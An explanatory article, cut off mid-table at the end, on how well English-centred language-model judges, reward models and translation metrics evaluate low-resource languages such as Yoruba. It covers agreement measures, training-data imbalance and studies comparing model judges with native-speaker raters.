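# Automatic evaluators in low-resource languages: whether English-centred models judge them well, and how to check

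## What automatic evaluators are and how their agreement with people is measured

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores or ranks text in place of a human reader. Most of the text it scores now comes from language models, and developers often use another language model as the evaluator. Most of these evaluator models were trained mainly on English text.

Suppose a team builds a chatbot for Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria. Nobody on the team reads Yoruba, so they ask a strong commercial model to grade a few thousand of the chatbot's answers from 1 to 5, and the average grade is 4.3. That average is meaningful only if the model's skill at grading English answers carries over to Yoruba, and the team needs a way to check this without reading the answers themselves.

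In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 33 that used a language model as an evaluator in multilingual or low-resource work. Eight of the 33 reported no comparison with human or reference verdicts. In one of those eight, Okewunmi and colleagues (2025) had three commercial models score answers in Yoruba, and no person checked the scores.

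### Judges, reward models and translation metrics

A judge is a language model with a prompt that tells it to grade. The prompt contains the question, the answer, the grading criteria and sometimes a reference answer. Out comes text: a score, a label or a preference, often with a sentence or two of justification. The criteria are the rubric. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used a short one for checking answers against a known correct answer:

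- 1: the answer fully addresses the question
- 0.5: the answer covers part of it
- 0: the answer fails, or conflicts with the facts

The rubric is usually in English even when the answer isn't. For example, Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, wrote their whole prompt in English, with a slot for the name of the language being evaluated. Some developers create a trained judge by fine-tuning a model on examples of grading. Prometheus is the best-known family of trained judges.

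A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and gives out one number, with no explanation. Its training data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability that the first response is the better one:

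$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the score. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, as do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. Training therefore doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale, so a higher average reward in Yoruba than in English wouldn't by itself show that the Yoruba answers are better. Developers use reward models mostly to train other models, or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Inaccurate scores for Yoruba answers do more damage in training than in measurement, because the chatbot learns from them.

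Translation metrics are smaller and more specialised. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) takes in a source sentence, a machine translation and a human reference translation. A multilingual encoder turns each of the three into a vector, and in the standard version a small network computes a quality score from the vectors. COMET is trained to predict human ratings. One version was trained on 12,000 rated translations from English into languages such as German, Japanese and Turkish. The training data included no African languages, but this version still produces a score for a Yoruba translation.

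Evaluators also differ in how many responses they assess at once. Pointwise evaluation grades one response on its own, and pairwise evaluation compares two, though Fu and Liu use "pairwise" when the judge is given a candidate alongside a reference. Judges can work either way. Reward models score each response separately, and the one with the higher score is preferred, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes. Most translation metrics work the same way.

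Both formats have problems. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that pairwise comparison scales badly, since the number of pairs grows from 15 for six systems to 1,770 for sixty. Pointwise grades scale well but can miss small differences, and they may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judges are also affected by the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. Their remedy, now common, is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict.

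### Why evaluators spread

Human rating is slow and far more expensive than using an automatic judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) paid about $157 for tens of thousands of verdicts from five current models, or roughly a third of a cent each. The temptation to use a judge instead of people is even stronger for languages in which raters are hard to find.

LLM judges are cheap, but it took a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues to persuade researchers to use them. They collected answers from six chatbots to 80 questions, on subjects from travel writing to mathematics, and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, pick the better answer in each pair. On the first round of questions, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Researchers have repeated the phrase "over 80% agreement" about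 LLM judges ever since.

The 85% figure covers only comparisons in which GPT-4 and the person both had a clear preference. It leaves out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order of the answers. With those included and counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, against 33% for random guessing, so GPT-4 still did as well as another person would have. In the comparisons that the 85% covers, agreement ranged from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones.

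A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to the Yoruba team. On ten mathematics questions, tested in both orders, GPT-4 graded a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of the misgraded problems when asked separately, but seeing the wrong answer misled it. When GPT-4 first wrote its own solution and was then given that solution as a reference, the failures dropped to 3 of 20. Even in English, in 2023, being able to produce a good answer did not guarantee being able to recognise a bad one, so a model that writes fluent Yoruba might still grade Yoruba poorly.

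These results are dated, since far stronger models have replaced GPT-4 as judges, and they cover only English. Other researchers have still applied them to other languages. Doğruöz and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Boughorbel and Hawasly translated the same question set into Arabic, used the same kind of judge, and relied on the English result to show that the judge could be trusted.

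### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little text, or little labelled data, for training models. Labelled data is text to which people have added the right answer, a rating or some other annotation. There is no agreed threshold, but researchers most often cite the scheme in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), in which Joshi, Santy and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. They measured labelled data by counting datasets in two large catalogues, and unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia pages. The table uses their figures, except for the size of class 3, which comes from a restatement in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

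| Class | What the languages have | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no text or labelled data | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Swahili, Amharic |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Afrikaans |
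| 4 | Much text, somewhat less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

The classes are a rough and dated guide. They are based on the number of labelled datasets available before today's language models, whatever the size of each dataset. Individual assignments can look odd. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* gives Slovene, an official language of the European Union, as an example of class 0. Most importantly, training data is very unequal across languages, and the classes describe what was in the catalogues by 2020 rather than how much Yoruba, for example, a particular evaluator has learned from.

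How a study defines "low-resource" affects what its findings show. Doğruöz and colleagues count classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, though they acknowledge that the scheme predates large language models. By that definition, 19 of their 33 papers cover at least one low-resource language. Without class 3, which includes Indonesian and Thai, the number falls to 13. A finding about "low-resource languages" can therefore be based on languages that current models already support fairly well.

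### Measures of agreement

To test an evaluator, researchers compare its verdicts with gold labels, which are the verdicts a study treats as correct. These labels usually come from people, but some come from models. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models label each answer as accurate or inaccurate, kept the labels on which the two agreed, and spot-checked the result. An evaluator that does well against such labels agrees with other models, but it may not agree with people.

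The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of items. Suppose a Yoruba reader and a judge each mark 100 answers as good or bad. They agree that 55 are good and 25 are bad, so their agreement is 80%. Of the other 20, the judge marks 15 as good that the reader marks as bad, and 5 as bad that the reader marks as good.

Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. The reader called 60% of the answers good and the judge 70%, so two raters who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the items. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

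$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Real cases look much the same: *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. The gap widens when nearly all the labels are the same, because chance then accounts for most of the agreement.

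Kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are conventionally called "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Agreement between people on the same task is a better yardstick. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.80 between pairs of human annotators, and 27 of 54 models came within one standard deviation of the human level or exceeded it. The annotators were fluent English speakers in North America, and they graded against a reference answer, which is easier than judging open-ended chat.

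Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each item, take the share of rater pairs that agree. The average of these shares is $\bar{P}$, and chance agreement is the sum of the squared overall proportions $p_j$ of each label $j$:

$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - \sum_j p_j^2}{1 - \sum_j p_j^2}$$

Suppose three raters judge four answers, which receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 votes for "good". Every pair of raters agrees on the two unanimous answers, but only one pair in three agrees on each of the split ones. The average agreement is therefore $\bar{P}$ = (1 + ⅓ + ⅓ + 1) / 4 = 0.67. Half of all the votes are "good", so chance agreement is 0.5 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.33.

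Agreement can also be measured without human raters. Fu and Liu gave one judge the same content in many languages and treated its verdicts in each language as those of a separate rater. The Yoruba team could run such a test without a Yoruba reader. It would detect a judge whose verdicts change with the language, but not one that makes the same mistakes in every language.

Kappa in this basic form treats a 4 and a 5 as plain disagreement, exactly like a 1 and a 5. For numerical scores researchers therefore often use correlation. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores, $x$ and $y$, follow a straight line:

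$$r = \frac{\sum u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum v_i^2}}$$

where $u_i$ is the score $x_i$ minus the average of all the $x$ scores, and $v_i$ is $y_i$ minus the average of all the $y$ scores.

Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. If no scores tie, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ the number of items. Suppose a reader grades five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a reward model scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 5.0. The order is nearly right, with only one neighbouring pair swapped, so ρ = 0.90. Pearson's $r$ is lower, 0.74, because the last score lies far off the line.

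Correlation does not show whether a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low. If a reader gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are a perfect 1, yet the judge is a point too generous every time. The Yoruba team's average of 4.3 could be a 3.3, and correlation would not reveal it. The problem also occurs in practice. In *Judge's Verdict*, 36 of the 54 models passed a correlation threshold of 0.80, but nine of those then failed the test on kappa. Percentage agreement can hide a similar shift. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports that judges with more than 90% agreement could still give models overall scores more than 10 points away from the human ones.

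Mean squared error does register generosity. It is the average squared gap between the evaluator's score and the human score:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum (x_i - y_i)^2$$

The judge that is one point too high on all four answers has a mean squared error of 1. A judge that is exactly right on three answers and two points off on the fourth has the same error, because squaring gives large misses more weight. Standard COMET training minimises mean squared error.

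For evaluators that choose between answers, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the response that the gold label marks as better. An evaluator that gets 36 of 50 pairs right has an accuracy of 72%. Guessing gets 50%, so 27 out of 50 (54%) would not show that the evaluator does better than chance. Guessing scores lower on some benchmarks, such as RewardBench 2 by Malik and colleagues. In most of that benchmark, the evaluator must pick the one right answer among four, so guessing gets 25% and an accuracy of 54% would be respectable.

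### Single answers and whole systems

All these measures can be computed on single answers, which gives item-level agreement. But often a team only wants to know which of several chatbots is best. It then needs system-level agreement, which is how closely the evaluator's ranking of whole systems matches the human ranking. An evaluator can do well on one kind of agreement and badly on the other.

Suppose people compare chatbots A and B on 100 questions and prefer A on 60. An automatic judge also prefers A on 60, but it and the people both choose A on only 36 questions and both choose B on 16. They agree 52% of the time, which is exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Yet the judge still gives A the same 60–40 win that people did. A judge that always chose the longer answer could produce this result if A's answer was longer on 60 questions and length was unrelated to what people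 preferred.

Suppose people prefer A on 52 of 100 questions, and another judge matches them everywhere except on 10 of those 52, where it picks B. Agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.80, which are both high, but the judge has B winning by 58 to 42 when people preferred A by 52 to 48. Even a few errors add up in an average when they all favour the same side, because there are none in the other direction, which would usually cancel them out.

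Han and Kim measured agreement on both individual comparisons and rankings, using the same 4,000 comparisons among nine chatbots, each with one human user's vote. For rankings they used Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across five current judges, the median kappa was 0.22 and the median τ was 0.67. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 but a τ of 0.89, because it ordered only two of the 36 pairs of chatbots differently from the human votes. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning switched off, did poorly on both measures, with a kappa of 0.05 and a τ of 0.17. The low kappas partly reflect noise in the votes, since each comparison had only one voter. Haiku did about as well on the 1,471 comparisons in languages other than English, but that result combines all those languages, so it is weak evidence of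 how well Haiku judges Yoruba.

The study also shows that extra data does little to help a judge whose errors are biased in one direction. With 25 verdicts, Haiku picked the same winner as people on 22 of the 23 pairs of chatbots where people had a clear preference. With up to 100 verdicts, Luna still didn't match people's choice on 16 of the 23.

A high rank correlation can also make an evaluator look better than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that, in tests of search engines, a high correlation is easier to reach when the test includes more systems and they differ more in quality, even for a judge that can't separate the best few. Arena, which runs a leaderboard based on users' votes, reported in 2026 that the ranking from its reward model's scores correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. The reward model picked the better of two models more than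 90% of the time when the true gap between them exceeded 10 points on Arena's scale. When the gap was within 5 points, neither the reward model nor the live votes could tell the models apart.

The level of agreement that matters to the Yoruba team depends on how it uses the grades. To choose between two very different chatbots, it can use a judge that is often wrong about single answers, as long as the mistakes don't favour either chatbot. If it wants to block bad answers before users see them, or to train the chatbot on the scores, the judge has to be right about individual answers.

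## How training data and model performance differ between languages

Language models learn a language mostly from web text, and far more of that text is in English than in any other language. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages. In its July 2026 release, English was the main language of 40.6% of pages, Turkish of 1.3% and Arabic of 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) places Hindi in a band between 0.1% and 1%. Hindi's share is probably in the lower half of that band, since *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) put Hindi and several other large Indian languages at about 0.5% combined.

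African languages have far less data. abumafrim (2026), a co-founder of the research group HausaNLP, reported that the 29 African languages detected in the January 2026 release together made up a record 0.057% of pages. Swahili had about 294,000 pages, and the other 28 languages, including Yoruba, shared the rest. The detector can identify only 160 languages. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) lists several that it can't recognise, including Acehnese and Buginese, so those languages have no measured share.

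Page counts are a crude measure because pages vary widely in length. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) instead counts tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Three large text collections together held about 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili and 258 million of Yoruba. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. If it had used all the Yoruba tokens in those collections, they would have made up less than 0.002% of the total. Based on figures in *AfrIFact* (2026), one of the three collections contains about five characters of Yoruba for each of the language's 46 million speakers.

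Few developers publish the language make-up of their training data. Meta did so for Llama 2 in 2023, reporting that English made up 89.7% of the data. For Llama 3, in 2024, it reported about 8% multilingual text, less than half the share of computer code. These models are old, and the shares in today's leading commercial models may be quite different.

Reward models and translation metrics need rated examples as well as raw text, and prepared datasets are even more skewed towards English than the web is. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) found that in late 2025, English-only data made up 57.4% of the volume on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such datasets. Arabic made up 0.2%, though it had 0.7% of web pages and 4.1% of the world's speakers. Persian has slightly more web pages than Arabic, but *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text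 NLP* still classes it as short of annotated data. A language can therefore have enough text to train a model to write it decently but too few ratings to train a decent evaluator.

### How scarcity could hurt an evaluator

A language model learns which wordings are normal by predicting the next token in its training text. A model used as a judge relies on the same knowledge to grade how well an answer reads. With little text to learn from, the model is less certain which wordings are normal, and it may rate a clumsy sentence as no less likely than a good one. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, suggest that this uncertainty helps explain why evaluators inflate scores in some languages.

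More text doesn't solve the whole problem, because native writers make mistakes too. A Finnish writer may write "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the standard "Thaimaahan". *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested five models on a sentence with this error, and three accepted it. Many of the paper's test sentences contain errors that native speakers often make, so models have probably seen them many times in training.

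Scarcity also affects how text is divided up before a model processes it. A tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build from the character sequences that occur most often in a sample. When English dominates the sample, common English words get a piece of their own, while a Yoruba word may be split into four or five. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) lists 10.7 gigabytes of English Wikipedia text and 54.4 megabytes of Swahili, so a sample that combined the two without correcting for the imbalance would contain about 200 times as much English as Swahili.

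Extra fragments make each verdict slower and more expensive, and may make it less accurate. Yoruba marks tone with accents, which distinguish words such as ọkọ (husband), ọkọ̀ (vehicle) and ọkọ́ (hoe). If the tokeniser splits off the accents, a judge has to put each word back together to check whether the writer chose the right one.

All the languages in a model also share one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on one language can improve performance in related ones, but in a model of fixed size, adding languages eventually leaves less capacity for each. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Developers can give a language with little text more weight by repeating that text. For further training on African languages, *AfriqueLLM* capped English at about 1.07 billion tokens and repeated 258 million tokens of Yoruba text until they reached 1.03 billion.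 The model therefore trained on about as much Yoruba as English, but the repetition added no new Yoruba text.

### English inside the model

Since English dominates the training data, a model might process other languages partly through English. Wendler and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). They wrote prompts with a single correct next word, such as a prompt to translate a French word into Chinese. A model computes its answer in a series of layers, and the researchers decoded the intermediate result at each layer as though it were the final output.

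The early layers gave nothing meaningful. In the middle layers the right concept appeared, but the English word for it was more probable than the Chinese one, even though neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word became more probable only near the final layer. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model works in a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, which is a weaker claim than that it translates everything into English first.

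Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used many of the same internal features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with separate features for the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" feature with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. English was still the default output language. Neither experiment included Yoruba or Swahili, where the links to the shared concepts may be weaker.

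If this picture is right, facts and reasoning learned in English should carry over to other languages fairly well, but fluency and register (how formal or warm a text is) less well, because each language has its own conventions for them. The second half of Burkert and colleagues' benchmark gives some support for this. They had 53 models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three small judge models scored how much of the meaning remained.

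In tests to find difficult sentences, a strong model mostly preserved numbers, dates, idioms and counterfactuals, even when translating into Fijian or Kinyarwanda and back. It tended to lose who had done what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". In the full results, sentences that relied on allusion or other unstated meaning averaged 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, those that relied on features like irony and hedging averaged 0.63, and plain control sentences averaged 0.79.

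Register also varies between languages, though it is harder to test in this way. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes Anthropic research from July 2026 that found Claude warm and reassuring in Hindi, rigorous in English, and brief and deferential in Arabic. If the tone a judge rewards shifts in the same way, it could grade the same answer differently in Hindi and English.

Facts transfer between languages less completely than the experiments on Llama and Claude might suggest. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics. Native speakers wrote the questions in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba and then translated them into English. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, which let them separate the effect of the language from that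 of not knowing the country.

On the British and American questions, the models averaged about 50% in English and about 27% in Yoruba. On the Nigerian questions, they averaged 20% in English and 11% in Yoruba. So the models lacked most of the Nigerian facts in every language, and asking in Yoruba instead of English roughly halved their score on those questions.

Afolabi and colleagues then asked the Nigerian questions in Yoruba but told the models to answer in English. This recovered only 1.9 of the 9 points lost. They conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yoruba doesn't know the fact. That explains most of the failures, but not why the same model does better when the question is in English. The models probably lost those points by misreading the question or failing to connect Yoruba words to a fact they learned in English. A judge also has to understand the question and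 make that connection, so it can't avoid the problem by writing its verdict in English.

### Performance in 2025 and 2026

The best current models have nearly closed the gap between English and other languages on multiple-choice knowledge tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, gives each model's score in a language as a percentage of its score in English. The table compares the current page with the versions online in October 2025 and June 2026. Each cell shows the scores of the best and worst models listed.

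| Language | October 2025 | June 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.7%, 80.1% | 96.8%, 92.4% | 99.4%, 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2%, 72.9% | 95.7%, 90.4% | 99.2%, 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5%, 64.7% | 91.1%, 78.3% | 99.2%, 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9%, 46.1% | 80.3%, 52.7% | 98.5%, 87.0% |

For the best model, the Yoruba shortfall fell from about 21% to 1.5% in roughly a year. That may not all be progress, because the test also changed. Older versions used a knowledge test translated by professionals into 14 languages. The current version uses Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages, and runs every model at its maximum thinking effort. Gaps are also harder to see when scores are near the top of a test.

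The cheaper models still have a gap between languages. Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 98.1% of its English score in Spanish but only 87.0% in Yoruba. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model listed, reaches 99.8% in Spanish and 98.5% in Yoruba. This pattern is expected if languages compete for a model's capacity, though the models also differ in other ways. The gap matters for evaluation because teams often choose a small model as their judge to save money.

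Models score lower on *NaijaFacts*, partly because it requires exact figures and isn't multiple choice. On the Nigerian questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 28% in English and 24% in Yoruba, GPT-5.6 scored 28% and 22%, and Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% in English to 2% in Yoruba. With 100 questions per language, Mistral's 15-point drop is real, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

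Training on a language doesn't necessarily help with facts. N-ATLaS is a small model adapted to Nigerian languages. Its developers used about 200,000 examples each for Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, and their human raters preferred its Igbo to its Yoruba. But Afolabi and colleagues measured its accuracy at 6% in Igbo, 8% in Yoruba and 12% in Hausa. A judge that rewarded the model's fluent Igbo without checking the facts would grade it far too highly.

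Performance differs most between languages in translation. In Burkert and colleagues' round-trip test, the average model scored 0.88 through German and 0.29 through Fijian. Across the 29 languages, scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. The main exception was Maltese, which scored about 0.74 with only 0.003% of Common Crawl's pages. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, and a large supply of professional translations probably made up for the lack of web text. Web share is therefore a decent first guess at how well models handle a language, but it can be badly wrong for a particular one.

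This gap is also narrowing. As the 53 models came out, the trend for the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. High-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve.

### Whether weak writing means weak judging

A model that writes poor Yoruba seems likely to judge it poorly too. The best argument for this is that a judge can't penalise an error it doesn't notice. Burkert and colleagues tested whether models notice grammatical errors, using the task that included the Finnish sentence. For each of 30 languages, professional linguists wrote sentences with and without grammatical errors and kept those that fooled at least two of five models. The final set had 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences per language.

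They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.36, and the median model was at chance. Models flagged only 45% of the sentences as wrong, although half of them were. A judge with this bias towards accepting errors would be too generous.

Models that scored near chance on these trick sentences scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on a sample of ordinary errors, so a current judge would probably catch most everyday mistakes. The test can't show whether judges are worse in low-resource languages, because each language had its own sentences and some sets were harder than others.

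Judging an answer also means checking whether it is true. Claude Opus 5 could supply only about a quarter of the Nigerian statistics in *NaijaFacts*. If the Yoruba team asked it to grade a chatbot's answer about Nigeria's fertility rate without a reference answer, its grade would often be a guess. Translating the answer into English first wouldn't help much, since Opus 5 did only slightly better on the English questions.

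There are also good reasons to doubt the inference. Recognising quality may be easier than producing it, just as people learning a language can usually read it better than they write it. The judge also may not need much of the language if it is given the right answer. Afolabi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to grade every response in *NaijaFacts*, in all five languages. The model was given the official figure and only had to decide whether the response matched it, which takes very little Yoruba, for example. But they left human checks of the grading to future work, so the judge's accuracy in each language is unknown.

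Another way to avoid having the judge read a low-resource language is to give it only English. In the round-trip test, the three judges saw the original sentence and its translation back into English, but not the Fijian or Tigrinya in between. Burkert and colleagues compared the judges' average scores with those of three professional linguists on 300 translations. The correlation was 0.80 for high-resource languages, 0.77 for the middle group and 0.78 for low-resource ones, so the judges did about equally well in all three groups.

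The drawback is that no person or model evaluated the text a Fijian reader would see. The linguists were native English speakers and also saw only the English. A translation can be ungrammatical or stilted and still become good English when translated back, because the same model translates in both directions. The method can measure how much meaning survives, but not whether the chatbot writes well in the target language.

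English instructions are a milder version of the same idea, and the evidence for them is mixed. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four open-weight judges score the same texts in 27 languages. Most of the texts were good and written by people. Translating the instructions and rubric from English into the language of the text lowered Aya Expanse's average score by 0.32 on a scale from 1 to 5, and raised Gemma 3's by 0.83. The largest drop for any language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. A drop that large for a competently written human text is almost certainly a failure of the judge. But Gemma gave oddly low scores with the English instructions on several tasks, so English isn't always the safer choice.

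Mehrabi and colleagues also state outright that how well a model generates text in a language doesn't predict how reliably it evaluates text in that language. This claim is stronger than their evidence allows, because it is based on separate studies of generation and evaluation. A direct test would measure both abilities in the same models.

The two tasks in *M-GATE* come close to such a test, if translation stands in for writing and spotting grammatical errors stands in for judging. Scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.56 across models, so models that translated better also tended to be better at finding errors, with many exceptions. Mistral's models were among the weakest at translation but in the upper half on grammar. Turning on reasoning improved Grok 4.20's translations but lowered its grammar accuracy from 60% to 49%. The GPT-5 models were among the best at translation but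 did poorly on grammar, so a team that chose its judge by translation quality could easily pick one that misses subtle errors.

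## Judges compared with native speakers, from GPT-4 in 2023 to the 2025 shared task

The most direct way to test a judge is to compare its ratings with native speakers' ratings of the same texts. Researchers ran three large tests like this between 2023 and 2025, two with GPT-4 as the judge and one with thirteen newer models. In the tests that ranked whole models, the better judges put them in much the same order as people did. The judges were considerably worse at grading single answers. Their accuracy also varied by language, and the languages they judged worst weren't always the ones with the least training data.

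### GPT-4's high scores in nine languages

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, made what they believe was the first such comparison outside English. Their texts came from a writing application built on GPT-4, which wrote about a page from a short prompt, filled the gap between two passages, or summarised a document. Three annotators rated each of the 7,373 texts, and GPT-4 then rated the same texts.

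The annotators and the judge used the same five criteria. They scored three of them from 0 to 2: whether the text sounds right to a native speaker, whether its content is good, and whether it follows the prompt. The other two were yes-or-no questions about offensive content and invented claims.

The data from Hada and colleagues cover nine languages, though they mention eight in their abstract, probably leaving out English. English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese belong to class 5 in the scheme by Joshi and colleagues, and Italian, Brazilian Portuguese and Czech belong to class 4. None is low-resource by the usual definitions, and Hada and colleagues use "lower-resource" for languages like Czech.

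The judge's prompts were all in English, and their descriptions of the criteria were close to those the annotators saw. GPT-4 did slightly better when it scored one criterion per call than when it scored all five at once. Adding examples of human ratings to the prompt made no significant difference.

GPT-4 appeared to do well. Hada and colleagues measured agreement with weighted F1, which scores how well one set of labels matches another from 0 to 1. In German, the annotators scored 0.93 with each other, and GPT-4 scored 0.93 with their majority verdict. In Czech the scores were 0.89 and 0.82, and in Japanese 0.91 and 0.78.

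GPT-4 gave most texts a 2, the top score, and was often right, because the annotators gave most of them a 2 as well. But it kept giving 2s when the annotators disagreed with one another or gave lower scores. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the annotators disagreed in 26% of cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave one of those texts a 0 or a 1. Japanese and Czech showed a similar pattern.

Texts that three native speakers disagree about are probably worse on average than texts all three like, even though there may be no right score for any one of them. A judge that gives full marks to both kinds hides that difference. GPT-4 was also grading its own writing, which may have raised its scores in every language.

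The high agreement is hard to interpret, because a judge that always answered "2" would also have agreed with people most of the time. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the agreement arose this way. They planned to repeat the study with a better mix of good and bad texts.

One of Hada and colleagues' smaller experiments avoids the problem. They shuffled 10% of the words in each text and checked whether GPT-4 lowered its score for how natural the text sounded. For texts written from a short prompt, the shuffling had no effect on its scores in Chinese or Japanese. They suggest that GPT-4 may be less sensitive in these languages, or that the languages have flexible word order. The second explanation is unlikely for Chinese, which relies heavily on word order. Another possibility is that the shuffling program used spaces to identify words. Chinese and Japanese don't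 put spaces between words, so such a program would have left the texts almost intact.

The group's follow-up, *METAL* (2024), collected native speakers' ratings of summaries in ten languages. It found that the reasons judges gave for their scores often differed from people's reasons. A judge can therefore give the right score without identifying what a native speaker noticed.

### PARIKSHA and ten Indian languages

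*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) was a much larger test by several of the same researchers. It covered Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada, Marathi, Odia, Bengali, Gujarati and Punjabi. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language instead of translating them from English. Five were about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One Kannada question was why film actors become prominent politicians in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka.

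The evaluation covered 30 models, with 12 to 20 in each language. They ranged from small open models not tuned for Indian languages to GPT-4o. The raters worked for Karya, a company that pays people across India for data work and recruits mainly in rural and marginalised communities. All were native speakers, and most had never worked with a language model's answers. They rated on a smartphone, recorded a spoken reason for each choice between two answers, and earned 10 rupees for about five minutes' work.

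The raters compared 21,690 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and scored 2,880 single answers for language quality, task quality and invented content. Three people rated each item, for a total of about 91,000 ratings. GPT-4 also rated every item, with similar instructions.

The table gives Fleiss' kappa, averaged over the ten languages.

| Questions | Comparing answers: people with people | Comparing answers: people with GPT-4 | Scoring one answer: people with people | Scoring one answer: people with GPT-4 |
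|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
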